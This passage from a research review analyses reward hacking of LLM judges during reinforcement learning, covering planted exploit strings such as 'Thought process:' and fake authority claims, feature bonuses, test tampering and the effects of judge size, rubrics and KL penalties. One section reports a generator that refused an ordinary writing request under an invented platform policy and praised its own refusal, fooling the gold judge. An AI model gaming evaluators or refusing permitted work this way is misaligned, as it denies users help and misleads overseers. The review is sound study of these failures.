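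Before reward training, the researchers measured propensity by drawing 4,000 outputs from each starting generator on each problem set, and they recorded the exposures. During training, they tested the generator on 200 outputs every ten steps. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of outputs that were wrong, showed the pattern and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two tests in a row.

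### What the main runs found

The generator exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in only 2, and in 5 runs it had neither.

These counts understate how well the false-positive rate predicts which patterns the generator exploits. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, a random exploited pattern has higher exposure than a random unexploited one about 97% of the time, and a higher false-positive rate about 94% of the time. An audit of the judge therefore gives a decent shortlist of the patterns likely to be exploited, but often ranks the wrong one first.

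Higher accuracy on ordinary answers did not protect a judge from being exploited. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B was 97.9% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the model it was fine-tuned from, but generators exploited it in all three of its hard-problem runs and the original model in only one of three. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original, and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 37%.

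Exposure also roughly predicted when a pattern would take hold. By the time a pattern met the test for exploitation, it had earned between 234 and 804 rewards. If the required number is roughly fixed, a pattern that earns rewards twice as fast should need about half as many steps, and the data fit this closely. By the researchers' fitted formula, the pattern with an exposure of 6.5 would take hold after about 40 steps, and the one with 2.8 after about 100 if no other pattern took hold first. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 steps of a main run.

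### Smaller doses

The planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, which is far more contamination than a developer would expect to have. The researchers therefore ran six more experiments with only two patterns each, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. In each pair, the generator wrote one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often. The figures below come from the first of the two runs for each pair:

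| Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | First exploit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | yes, at step 60 |
| Sham explanation | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | no |
| "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | yes, at step 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | no |
| Sham explanation | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | yes, at step 60 |
| Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | no |

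The pattern with the higher exposure appeared first in all six runs. Propensity decided the order in the first two pairs and the false-positive rate decided it in the third, so a developer who measured only one factor would have mispredicted at least one pair.

The predictions of timing were less accurate. Every first exploit fell within the range predicted before training, but the ranges were wide (44 to 153 steps in one run). All six exploits also came early, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step, so the patterns were spreading faster than their initial exposure implied.

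None of the three runs without planted patterns led to exploitation, but all three matching runs with them did. Across the runs with the first four judges, the generator exploited none of the patterns planted at a dose of 0.3%, 2 of 112 at 1.2% and 7 of 112 at 4.0%. Exploitation rose with the dose, as expected, but the trend falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.056) because it rests on nine exploits.

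### Why only hard prompts

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the base model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, some patterns had an exposure as high as 9.4 and still didn't spread. The judges accepted the planted patterns about equally often on both sets, so false-positive rates can't explain why exploitation happened only on the hard problems.

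Part of the explanation lies in how GRPO computes the advantage. Take a group of eight outputs, of which a share q earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The group mean is q, so a rewarded output lies 1 − q above it. The sample standard deviation, which divides the squared differences by 7 instead of 8, is √(8q(1 − q)/7). Dividing one by the other gives:

advantage of a rewarded output = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

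If only one output in the group of eight earns a reward, q is 1/8 and that output's advantage is √6.125, or about 2.47. If six earn a reward, q is 6/8 and each has an advantage of about 0.54. An exploit that earns the only reward in its group therefore has more than four times the advantage of an exploit that is one of six rewarded outputs. (The earlier example with six accepted lighthouse stories gave 0.58 because it divided by 8 instead of 7 when calculating the standard deviation. Dividing by 8 gives √((1 − q)/q), which *SPPO* (2026) derives as the approximation for large groups.)

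A rejected output also loses more on an easy prompt. Its advantage is about −0.35 when q is 1/8 and −1.62 when q is 6/8. For an exploit that passes 63% of the time, the average advantage is then:

- hard prompt: 0.63 × 2.47 − 0.37 × 0.35 ≈ +1.43
- easy prompt: 0.63 × 0.54 − 0.37 × 1.62 ≈ −0.26

Training suppresses this exploit on the easy prompt because honest attempts pass more often. A pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the rest of the group. The exploit that passes 90% of the time would still gain on the easy prompt, but only about 0.32 per output, compared with 2.19 on the hard prompt.

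In the actual runs, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of early outputs on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones, so the contrast was smaller than in this example. A rewarded exploit had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the false-positive rate in their formula with the expected advantage, the new score separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better, mainly because it ranked the harmless patterns on easy problems lower.

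Dividing by the standard deviation does not explain the whole effect, because subtracting the group mean already favours rare successes. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the division gives extra weight to very easy prompts as well as very hard ones. Without it, a rewarded output in these runs would still have had an advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems and between 0.33 and 0.39 on easy ones. The comparison is also flawed because the hard and easy problems came largely from different collections. The gap in advantage remains within a single collection, but the researchers did not train on hard and easy problems from the same source.

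Other work supports the role of the expected advantage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained a chosen trigger. The loss of accuracy grew with the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by its advantage. Accuracy ended at 0.6% when the trigger was the word "python" and levelled off at 64.3% when it was the opener "Certainly", compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The generator did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

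When the judge decides whether stories are hopeful, a prompt is hard if the base model's stories seldom earn a yes. On a prompt where three quarters of its stories already pass, training favours a bleak story with a tacked-on cheerful line only if that kind of story passes more than three quarters of the time. On a hard prompt, such as one asking for a hopeful story without a happy ending, a much less reliable trick would be enough.

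### After the first exploit

A developer who finds a flaw may simply block it. Lyu and colleagues tried this by repeating four of their runs with a fixed rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate. This changed nothing important because the generator had been exploiting a different pattern and did so again. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the generator had exploited first in the original run. Another pattern took hold only 10 steps later than the original had in one run, and 20 steps later in the other.

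Ranking weaknesses by exposure correctly identified the first exploit in three of these four runs, while ranking them by false-positive rate identified it in none. The exposure ranking was wrong in the other run because its top-ranked weakness, a fake system notice, gave the generator almost no advantage. The notice passed 30% of the time, compared with an average of 26% for the starting generator's outputs.

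Exposure at the start is also a poor predictor of what happens later. In three of the six low-dose runs, the second planted pattern had replaced the first by step 300. In one of these pairs, "Thought process:" replaced the brace. Once the brace filled most groups, the average reward approached the brace's acceptance rate of about 69%, so another brace earned no more than average. "Thought process:" passed 86% of the time, so it could still become more common. In every run where a later pattern took hold, that pattern had the higher false-positive rate. But a high rate doesn't help a pattern that the generator has stopped producing, which is apparently why sham explanations never overtook claims of authority in one run.

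A pattern needs a fairly high propensity to get started, and the judge's preferences become more important once exploits compete mainly with each other, so the pattern found in a collapsed generator may not be the one that started the collapse.

A much larger set of experiments gives some reason for caution about exposure. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small Qwen3 generators 325 times on programming problems with a loophole in the automatic tests, so no judge was involved. Generators that started with a higher hacking rate did not always reach a 50% rate sooner, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times. The range of 234 to 804 rewards comes from one generator and one training recipe, and probably doesn't carry over to others.

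One of their loopholes gave full reward to programs that passed a few example tests visible in the prompt. Among the programs that passed only those tests, ordinary mistakes were fairly common, and programs with the expected outputs written in were much rarer. Based on the number of wrong rewards, we would expect the mistakes to dominate, but the written-in answers did. This is probably because a mistaken program passes one problem by luck, and the generator can't repeat that on the next, whereas copying the expected outputs works wherever examples are visible. Exposure seems to require patterns that the generator can reuse across prompts, as all fourteen of Lyu and colleagues' patterns were.

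Deng and colleagues also found that hacking began earlier when training started with easy problems than it did with many other orders. They suggest that starting with easy problems leaves the hard ones together at the end, where honest solutions rarely compete with a hack. This explanation fits the arithmetic above.

### A judge with a known preference

The exploits so far replace the answer altogether. A generator can also keep answering and add something the judge likes. To study this, Wang and colleagues built a training environment called CHERRL. One judge scores each answer against a rubric, giving what they call the clean score. A second judge checks only whether the answer contains a certain feature, and returns 1 or 0:

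reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The second term works much like a single-question reward, except that the researchers know the question is worthless. Each setting used one of four features: a favoured word or phrase, a warm or polite tone, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed three-part format. The generator, Qwen3-4B, was trained with GRPO on either instruction-following tasks or medical questions, which made eight settings in total. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and no setting included planted examples.

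The researchers define the onset of hacking by two signals. One is the average gap between the reward and the clean score. The other is how often the feature appears among outputs with a reward of at least 0.99, as counted by text-matching rules. They smooth both signals over five steps and find the first step at which both exceed their thresholds. They repeat this for twelve pairs of thresholds, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and frequencies of 15% to 30%, and take the most common step as the onset.

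By this definition, onset is the point at which the feature has spread, whether or not the answers have become worse. The clean score cancels out of the gap, leaving 0.5 times the share of outputs that received the bonus, so a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of outputs received it.

Six of the eight settings reached an onset. The odds ratio in the last column compares good and bad answers from the first 60 steps, where a good answer has a clean score above 0.5. It is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in a bad one:

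| Task | Feature | Onset | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Tone | step 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical questions | Words | step 91 | 0.91 |
| Instruction following | Words | step 116 | 1.09 |
| Instruction following | Format | step 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | step 460 | 0.57 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | step 478 | 0.53 |
| Instruction following | Tone | none | not reported |
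| Medical questions | Format | none | not reported |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a generator finds a feature sooner if that feature often accompanies good answers, because training on the clean score then strengthens both. The table broadly fits this, but the early features have odds ratios close to 1, so they were about equally common in good and bad answers. The clearest contrast is self-praise, which was more common in bad answers and took hold late.

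The association seems too weak to explain such a long delay. An odds ratio of 0.53 means that if half of the other answers are good, about 35% of the self-praising ones are. Even if a good answer scores 0.5 higher than a bad one, this difference lowers the self-praising answers' average score by only about 0.08, while the bonus adds 0.5. Reducing the net gain from 0.5 to 0.42 would hardly be enough to delay the onset from step 68 to step 460.

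The researchers' follow-up runs also count against the explanation. They changed the bonus to 0.3 and 1.0 in two settings, the format on instruction-following tasks and the words on medical questions. With both bonuses, the format had the higher odds ratio (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87), but its onset came much later, at steps 316 and 262, against 133 and 70 for the words. The researchers say the relationship holds for every bonus size, but it does not hold for this pair.

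How often the generator produced each feature at the start may matter more. The second judge gives the bonus whenever it detects the feature, so how often the generator receives the bonus in CHERRL depends almost entirely on how often it produces the feature. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity explains the two settings without an onset, because a warm closing is unusual in an instruction-following task and a rigid format is unusual in a medical answer. They don't compare starting frequencies across the settings, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

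### How fast a preference spreads

In five of the six hacked settings, all except the format, use of the feature rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. On medical questions, with the usual bonus of 0.5, the favoured words went from appearing in 20% of outputs to 60% in 18 steps. On instruction-following tasks, the format took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to difficulty. When they asked the untrained Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the favoured words in 100% of 300 trials, the tone in about 99%, self-praise in 95% and the format in only 66%. Difficulty may well slow the spread, but a generator that can produce a format on request two thirds of the time should not stay below 30% for lack of ability alone. The format may also have clashed with the tasks, since instructions often prescribe a structure. There is only one hacked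 format setting, which is too few to tell.

Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely changed how fast the format spread. This may be partly because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the bonus accounts for most of the variation in those rewards, doubling it also nearly doubles the standard deviation, and the advantage barely changes. A larger bonus should matter more early on, when the feature is rare and the clean scores cause most of the variation. This fits the result for favoured words on medical questions, where onset moved from step 133 to step 70 with the larger bonus.

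A later exploit did more harm than the earliest ones. On a medical benchmark, the untrained generator scored 42.8, and training on the clean score alone raised this to 47.4. The generator trained with the tone preference scored 43.2, so it lost most of the benefit of training but did no worse than the untrained generator. The one trained with the preference for self-praise began to exploit it almost 400 steps later than the tone generator exploited its own preference, yet scored only 36.1. Self-praise also caused the largest loss on the instruction-following benchmark.

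### Learning a phrase

Neither experiment varied the wording of the judge's question, but both show that a generator can quickly pick up a rewarded phrase, even one unrelated to the task. In CHERRL, one judge favored the word "empower" and another favored closings such as "feel free to ask", and both phrasings spread within about 120 steps without any planting.

The generator in CHERRL took more than 450 steps to exploit a preference for self-praise. In the low-dose runs of Lyu and colleagues, the generator took only 50 or 60 steps to adopt sham explanations and claims of authority, which also assure the judge that the answer is good. The tasks and rewards differ, but the obvious reason for the gap is that Lyu and colleagues had already taught their generator the exact phrases, while the generator in CHERRL had to start from whatever self-praise it happened to write.

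A generator trained against a judge of hopeful stories is more likely to exploit ordinary phrases first than a planted verdict, because hardly any story contains a planted verdict. If the judge slightly overrates stories that mention a sunrise or use the word "hope", the generator can receive extra reward from the first step, since many of the base model's stories already do this. This is an extrapolation from mathematics and rubric scores, and nobody has tested it on stories.

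### Exploits that nobody planted

Both experiments used one small generator and artificial conditions. In Lyu and colleagues' study, the 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned versions of the generator, and the detectors recognise only the fourteen known patterns. CHERRL's second judge rewards its feature consistently, whereas a real judge's preferences are probably weaker and more erratic. Gupta and Joshi also list CHERRL among the studies whose main results rest on a single random seed or a single pairing of generator and judge.

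Developers can also plant exploits by accident, because they often fine-tune generators on text written by other models, which can contain exploits. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested this with a reward that the generator could obtain by tampering with the test program. According to Gupta and Joshi, hacks made up only 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples, yet two of six generators began hacking within 100 steps of reward training, and their real performance collapsed. Without such examples, two of eight generators learned to hack, and their performance levelled off. *Countdown-Code* also compared fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and found that the share of hacks strongly affected later behaviour.

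When a model has little natural tendency to exploit a weakness, exploitation can appear slowly or not at all. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to hack programming tasks very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' three runs without planted patterns, which used the most vulnerable of their first four judges.

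Other generators have found exploits without help, such as the one that answered "Thought Process:" to nearly everything. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment, in which a judge gave yes-or-no verdicts on mathematics and 5 of 10 runs collapsed, most of them to empty outputs within about 170 steps. The runs differed only in their random seed, so chance in the early samples can apparently decide whether a generator finds an exploit. Exposure gives an expected number of wrong rewards, and when that number is far below one per step, the actual number can vary a lot from run to run.

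*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a stranger case, in which Qwen3-4B was trained to answer factual questions with GPT-4o as the judge. Around step 400, its judged accuracy on a separate set of questions jumped from about 5% to about 95%, but only 6.7% of the answers marked correct contained the reference answer. The generator had started using headings, bullet points, bold type and the label "Key context:" in its answers. The other generators and reward mixtures in the same experiments showed nothing unusual. To predict this from exposure, a developer would have had to think of testing that layout on the judge before training.

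## Which judges and training settings make overfitting worse?

How often a generator writes an exploit before reward training depends largely on its history, but the developer chooses the judge, what the judge reads, and how long and how hard to train. Some researchers have tested these choices by training generators under different settings and comparing the results. Others only gave bad answers to a fixed judge and counted how many it accepted, which shows that the judge has a weakness but not that a generator would find it.

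### Judge size

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of judge size without training generators, by giving their ten empty replies to seven versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The false-positive rate was lowest for the smallest model, rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. However, the smallest model barely agreed with human graders on ordinary answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.10. The 14-billion model agreed with them as well as the 72-billion one did (0.88 for both), so Zhao and colleagues recommend mid-sized judges.

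They tentatively suggest that the smallest model may only compare strings, and so rejects anything that looks unlike the reference answer. Slightly larger models may accept answers with a loosely similar meaning, mid-sized ones may compare carefully, and the largest may solve the problem themselves and fail to check the submitted answer. The curve also comes from a single model family. Size made little difference for the two Llama 3 judges, which accepted 77% of the empty replies at 8 billion parameters and 81% at 70 billion.

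The image experiments of Wu and colleagues point the other way, and they did involve training. The judges were vision-language models with 1 to 26 billion parameters, fine-tuned on people's preferences between images, and the reward was the yes-probability from a comparison of two images. The training method, ReFL, differs from GRPO in that it passes the judge's gradient straight into the image generator, which therefore doesn't have to stumble on a rewarded image by chance. Human raters then checked whether the images showed what the prompts asked for:

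| Judge | Judge's accuracy on unfamiliar image pairs | Human score, Seedream-3.0 | Human score, FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | – | 74.1 | 67.0 |
| 1 billion | 69.1% | 74.9 | 70.7 |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 75.3 | 72.4 |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 79.5 | 72.2 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 81.6 | 73.0 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 84.8 | 73.6 |

Larger judges clearly led to better images, at least for Seedream. The claim that they also reduced hacking rests on the variance of the reward, which stayed high until late in training with the 26-billion-parameter judge and almost vanished with the two smallest. Reward variance is a poor measure of diversity, and a larger judge may just spread its scores more widely. The human scores are better evidence, but they don't show that small judges did any damage, because training with even the 1-billion-parameter judge improved both generators. Larger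 judges were also more accurate, which could explain the better images without any change in hacking.

The two results are compatible. In their size comparison, Zhao and colleagues measured only how fixed judges react to ten set replies, while Wu and colleagues measured what generators became after training. The judges also differed. The Qwen models were general-purpose, whereas the image judges had been trained for exactly this comparison, and that can matter more than size. The judge from *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 graded answers, accepted only 1.1% of the empty replies, compared with 12.6% for the original model. The grades came from Qwen2.5-72B, which itself accepted two thirds of the empty replies. (Special training is no guarantee, though, as General-Verifier's 87% on "Thought process:" shows.)

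A third study, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), combined training runs with a more direct measure of hacking. Its "gold" judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored answers to general user requests from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores, then used these smaller judges to supply the reward for training generators. The gold judge only evaluated the trained generators. If the training judge's scores rise while the gold judge's scores fall, the generator is exploiting errors that only the training judge makes.

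Generators overfit to every judge that scored without reasoning first, whatever its size. Most eventually reached the maximum reward of 9 but scored poorly with the gold judge. With larger judges, performance generally peaked higher and declined later, so early stopping is more useful with a larger judge, but long training still isn't safe. This is probably the most relevant result on size for a developer with an ordinary text judge, because it measured the whole course of training.

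### What the judge reads

Zhao and colleagues also tried removing the problem from the judge's prompt, leaving only the submitted answer and the reference. This was again a test of fixed judges. The average false-positive rates for the ten empty replies were:

| Test set | Qwen2.5-72B, with problem | Without | Qwen2.5-7B, with problem | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
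| High-school mathematics (MATH) | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Mixed subjects | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Open-domain reasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

The sharp drop on mathematics supports the idea that large judges solve the problem themselves when they can see it. But Qwen2.5-7B still accepted "Solution" on 22% of the MATH set without seeing the problem. The audit by Lyu and colleagues also left out the problem and found high rates, which suggests that the benefit depends on the judge or on the rest of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out the problem for mathematics but are more cautious elsewhere, because a judge often needs the question to tell whether two long answers mean the same thing.

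A judge of hopeful stories has no problem to solve, so we have less reason to expect a benefit. The nearest equivalent would be to hide the writing prompt and show the judge only the story. That could make one form of collapse easier, because the judge could no longer notice that the generator was asked for a story about a lighthouse and wrote its usual one about an orchard.

Giving the judge a rubric for each request also failed to prevent overfitting. Liu and colleagues had the gold judge write the rubrics, then gave them to a 14-billion-parameter judge during both fine-tuning and generator training. The judge's agreement with the gold judge rose slightly, from 0.88 to 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. Generators trained against it still earned high rewards but poor gold scores. Rubrics improved agreement much more when the judge had no fine-tuning (0.42 to 0.61),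 but the researchers did not report results for generators trained against that judge with rubrics.

A rubric's criteria may matter more than its level of detail. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a training experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which even a strong judge did not prevent hacking. The rubric-based judge preferred the trained generator on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the base model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that check whether an answer contains something, such as a particular medical fact. The generator satisfied more of these checks by writing longer answers packed with claims. By the same logic, "Does the story mention a better future?" should be easier to exploit than "Is this story hopeful?", although the experiment did not compare these two kinds of question.

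### Judges that reason before answering

Combining step-by-step reasoning with voting does not reliably reduce a judge's mistakes. When Zhao and colleagues tested the combination, it helped one fixed Qwen judge on average and hurt another, and the results also varied by subject. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on the mixed-subject questions but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on school arithmetic, where Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Llama 3 8B's rate fell from 82% to about 8% on competition mathematics but barely changed on school arithmetic.

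Majority voting can't be expected to fix a mistake that a judge makes consistently. If a judge accepts an empty answer with probability 0.3 on each independent try, the majority of five tries accepts it only 16% of the time. If the probability is 0.7, the majority accepts it 84% of the time. Voting therefore makes systematic errors more frequent even as it reduces random ones, and a generator gains the most reward from systematic errors.

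To test reasoning judges in training, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models to imitate the gold judge's written analyses and scores, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. They then trained three generators (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps, using GRPO without a KL penalty. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores rose along with the reward, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. A developer who saw only these scores would conclude that reasoning judges had solved the overfitting problem.

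When a user asked for at least 350 words on habits a person should change to become successful, however, the Llama generator trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge refused, claiming that platform policy forbade it to write text. It then added a line marking the end of its response, a note saying that the refusal was correct, and an invented policy that banned exactly this request. The gold judge treated the policy as real, reasoned that the refusal complied with it, and gave the answer a 9. Liu and colleagues read 100 of the generator's outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

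The rising gold scores were therefore reward hacking, and applying a single strategy to every request is also a severe form of mode collapse. The case also fills a gap in the evidence on planted verdicts, because this generator learned to praise its own answer without being fine-tuned on text that does so. This took hundreds of steps, as one would expect if such text was very rare at the start.

The trick also worked on judges that were not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama generator's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which ranked the generator above Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's harder, mostly technical prompts, the generator scored only 39%. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's prompt and added rules against this specific pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it. The other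 two generators did not do as well on the benchmark, so the result may depend partly on Llama.

It is not clear why these exploits fooled the gold judge when those learned from ordinary judges did not, but training a judge to imitate the gold judge's reasoning seems to matter more than the judge's accuracy. The ordinary 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (0.878 against 0.859). When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without the gold judge's analyses, generators hacked them as they had hacked the ordinary judges and scored badly with the gold judge. One of these judges, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with the gold judge almost exactly as closely (0.860) as the 4-billion-parameter judge that had learned from the analyses.

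A judge trained to reason like the gold judge may acquire the same blind spots, so an exploit that works on one would also work on the other. But this doesn't fully explain why the outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, which no judge had learned to imitate. Perhaps the longer search led to a trick that works on many language models.

The length of the judges' reasoning also mattered. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter judges to imitate analyses averaging about 40, 200 and 980 tokens. Generators trained with the judges that wrote the shortest analyses had the largest declines in gold score, and those trained with the judges that wrote the longest did best. But the highest gold scores came at least partly from invented policies, so this is weak evidence that longer reasoning produces better answers.

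The image experiments are a little more encouraging because people rated the results. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their 8-billion-parameter judge on written explanations of preferences, Seedream's score from human raters rose from 81.6 to 83.6. During training the judge gave its verdict before any explanation, so the benefit came from what it had already learned rather than from reasoning about each image. This is a single comparison, and it measures how well images match prompts rather than how much reward hacking occurs.

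### The KL penalty

In training runs, a stronger KL penalty has mostly either failed to prevent hacking or prevented both hacking and learning. The penalty is meant to limit hacking by keeping the generator close to the base model.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B against their 14-billion-parameter ordinary judge with KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The gold judge's scores showed a similar pattern of hacking at every weight. Liu and colleagues note that this agrees with Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which found that a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score. That paper introduced the design with a gold judge and smaller judges that imitate it.

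*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same trade-off with a different kind of reward. The generator, Qwen3-4B, answered medical questions, and a judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on each item of a long checklist. The reward was the weighted sum of the verdicts. A language model scored the answers for coverage, using checklists like those used in training. It also scored them for appropriateness, using criteria that physicians wrote and that gave no reward, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. After 300 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

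The researchers then tried penalty weights of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.04. Appropriateness recovered only when the generator stopped learning. At 0.04, the generator was close to the untrained model on both measures and in answer length. This is consistent with the penalty restraining both useful and harmful changes. The same weight can have very different effects in different software, so 0.04 is not a general threshold, and a finer search might find a better compromise.

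The KL penalty may do more for diversity than for answer quality. When Perez and colleagues raised its weight from 0.35 to 0.40, they prevented most of the loss of diversity. But their task was of a different kind, and Zhao and colleagues' generator collapsed onto two words despite a weight of 0.01. Neither Liu and colleagues nor *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured output diversity in their KL comparisons, so these runs can't show whether the penalty helps diversity more than quality.

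### Training length

Longer training gives a generator more chances to find an exploit and more time to amplify it. Nearly all the training evidence fits this, but the timing of the useful and harmful phases varies widely.

In the medical experiment, most of the decline in appropriateness came early in training. In a separate set of runs, evaluated at intervals on 300 prompts, the score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and reached 23.8 by the end, so more than 60% of the loss occurred in the first sixth of training. With the reasoning judges of Liu and colleagues, however, the most effective exploit took at least 700 steps to emerge.

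Step counts are also a poor unit for comparing studies. Fifty steps of the medical training involved 25,600 judged answers (64 prompts per step, with eight answers each), as many as 100 steps in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. Even when studies are compared by the number of judged answers, the point at which hacking starts depends on the judge, how common the exploit is and how difficult the prompts are. None of these experiments supports treating a fixed number of steps as safe.

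Limiting the length of each answer did not help either. The trained medical generator wrote about four times as much as the untrained one, so verbosity seemed a likely cause of the problem. Halving the maximum length during training made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness was still only 27.1, evidently because shorter answers could still earn easy points.

### Graded rewards and group normalisation

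In theory, a graded reward narrows the range of outputs more than a binary one, because it favours some acceptable outputs over others. The medical study comes closest to comparing the two directly in training, but it measured quality, not diversity.

In one version, the researchers grouped the checklist into two to five broad requirements. The judge either gave a yes-or-no verdict on each or scored it from 0 to 3. With yes-or-no verdicts, average appropriateness was 36.8 and coverage was 35.0. With scores, they were 36.3 and 35.1. These differences are far smaller than the variation between random seeds.

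Two other versions come closer to a single-question reward. In one, the researchers merged the checklist into a single description, and the judge gave one yes-or-no verdict. In the other, the judge read the original checklist as a whole and gave one score from 1 to 10. Appropriateness was 36.9 in the first version and 36.7 in the second, about ten points higher than when the researchers added up separate verdicts, but still far below the untrained model's 54.1. A single overall judgment was therefore less harmful here than many small ones.

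The binary version had lower coverage, 33.5 compared with 34.9, probably because about two thirds of its groups of eight answers were ties, with every answer receiving the same verdict. Such groups provide no training signal for GRPO. If every answer had the same chance of passing, ties would be that common only if about 5% or 95% of answers passed. A 10-point scale produces fewer ties, but the two versions also worded the criteria differently, so the scale may not fully explain the difference in coverage.

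Unlike these graded rewards, the reward Wu and colleagues used was a yes-probability. They compared two ways of getting it from an 8-billion-parameter judge. For Seedream, the human score was 81.0 when the judge rated a single image and 81.6 when it compared the image with a reference. For FLUX, the scores were 71.6 and 73.0. Wu and colleagues did not train a generator on plain 0-or-1 verdicts, so the comparison doesn't show whether the yes-probability itself encourages hacking.

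Group normalisation could make fine-grained rewards more dangerous by magnifying tiny score differences. Liu and colleagues' runs had the right conditions for this, because the reward was the judge's probability-weighted average score and training continued after many generators had come close to the maximum of 9. But neither these runs nor those in the medical study were repeated without normalisation, so the size of the effect is unknown. Group normalisation isn't necessary for collapse, since Zhao and colleagues' failed run used REINFORCE instead of GRPO.

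### The settings side by side

The ratings in the last column reflect how directly each study measured the effect and how many independent comparisons support it.

| Condition | Effect on hacking or collapse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger general-purpose judge | More false positives above 14 billion parameters in Qwen2.5, little change in Llama 3 | Weak: fixed judges only |
| Larger judge trained for the task | Later hacking and a higher peak for text, better human scores for images | Moderate: training runs in two studies, but only one measured hacking directly |
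| Problem removed from the judge's prompt | Far fewer false positives in mathematics, less benefit in open-domain reasoning | Weak to moderate: two fixed judges from one family |
| Step-by-step prompting with majority voting | Better or worse, depending on model and subject | Moderate that it is unreliable: four fixed judges |
| Rubric added to an ordinary judge | No protection | Moderate: training runs with one judge size |
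| Judge trained to imitate a stronger judge's reasoning | Higher scores from the stronger judge, which one generator earned by deceiving it | Moderate: training runs, with outputs read closely for one generator |
| Stronger KL penalty | Little protection for quality unless learning also stops, possibly more for diversity | Moderate for quality, weak for diversity: training runs |
| More training steps | Usually worse, with onset anywhere from tens to hundreds of steps | Strong on direction: training runs in several studies |
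| Shorter maximum answer length | No clear effect | Weak to moderate: training runs in one medical study |
| Graded instead of binary reward | No clear difference in quality, effect on diversity unknown | Weak: training runs in one medical study |
| Group normalisation with graded rewards | Should magnify trivial preferences | Very weak: arithmetic only |

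## How can overfitting to the judge be told from real improvement?

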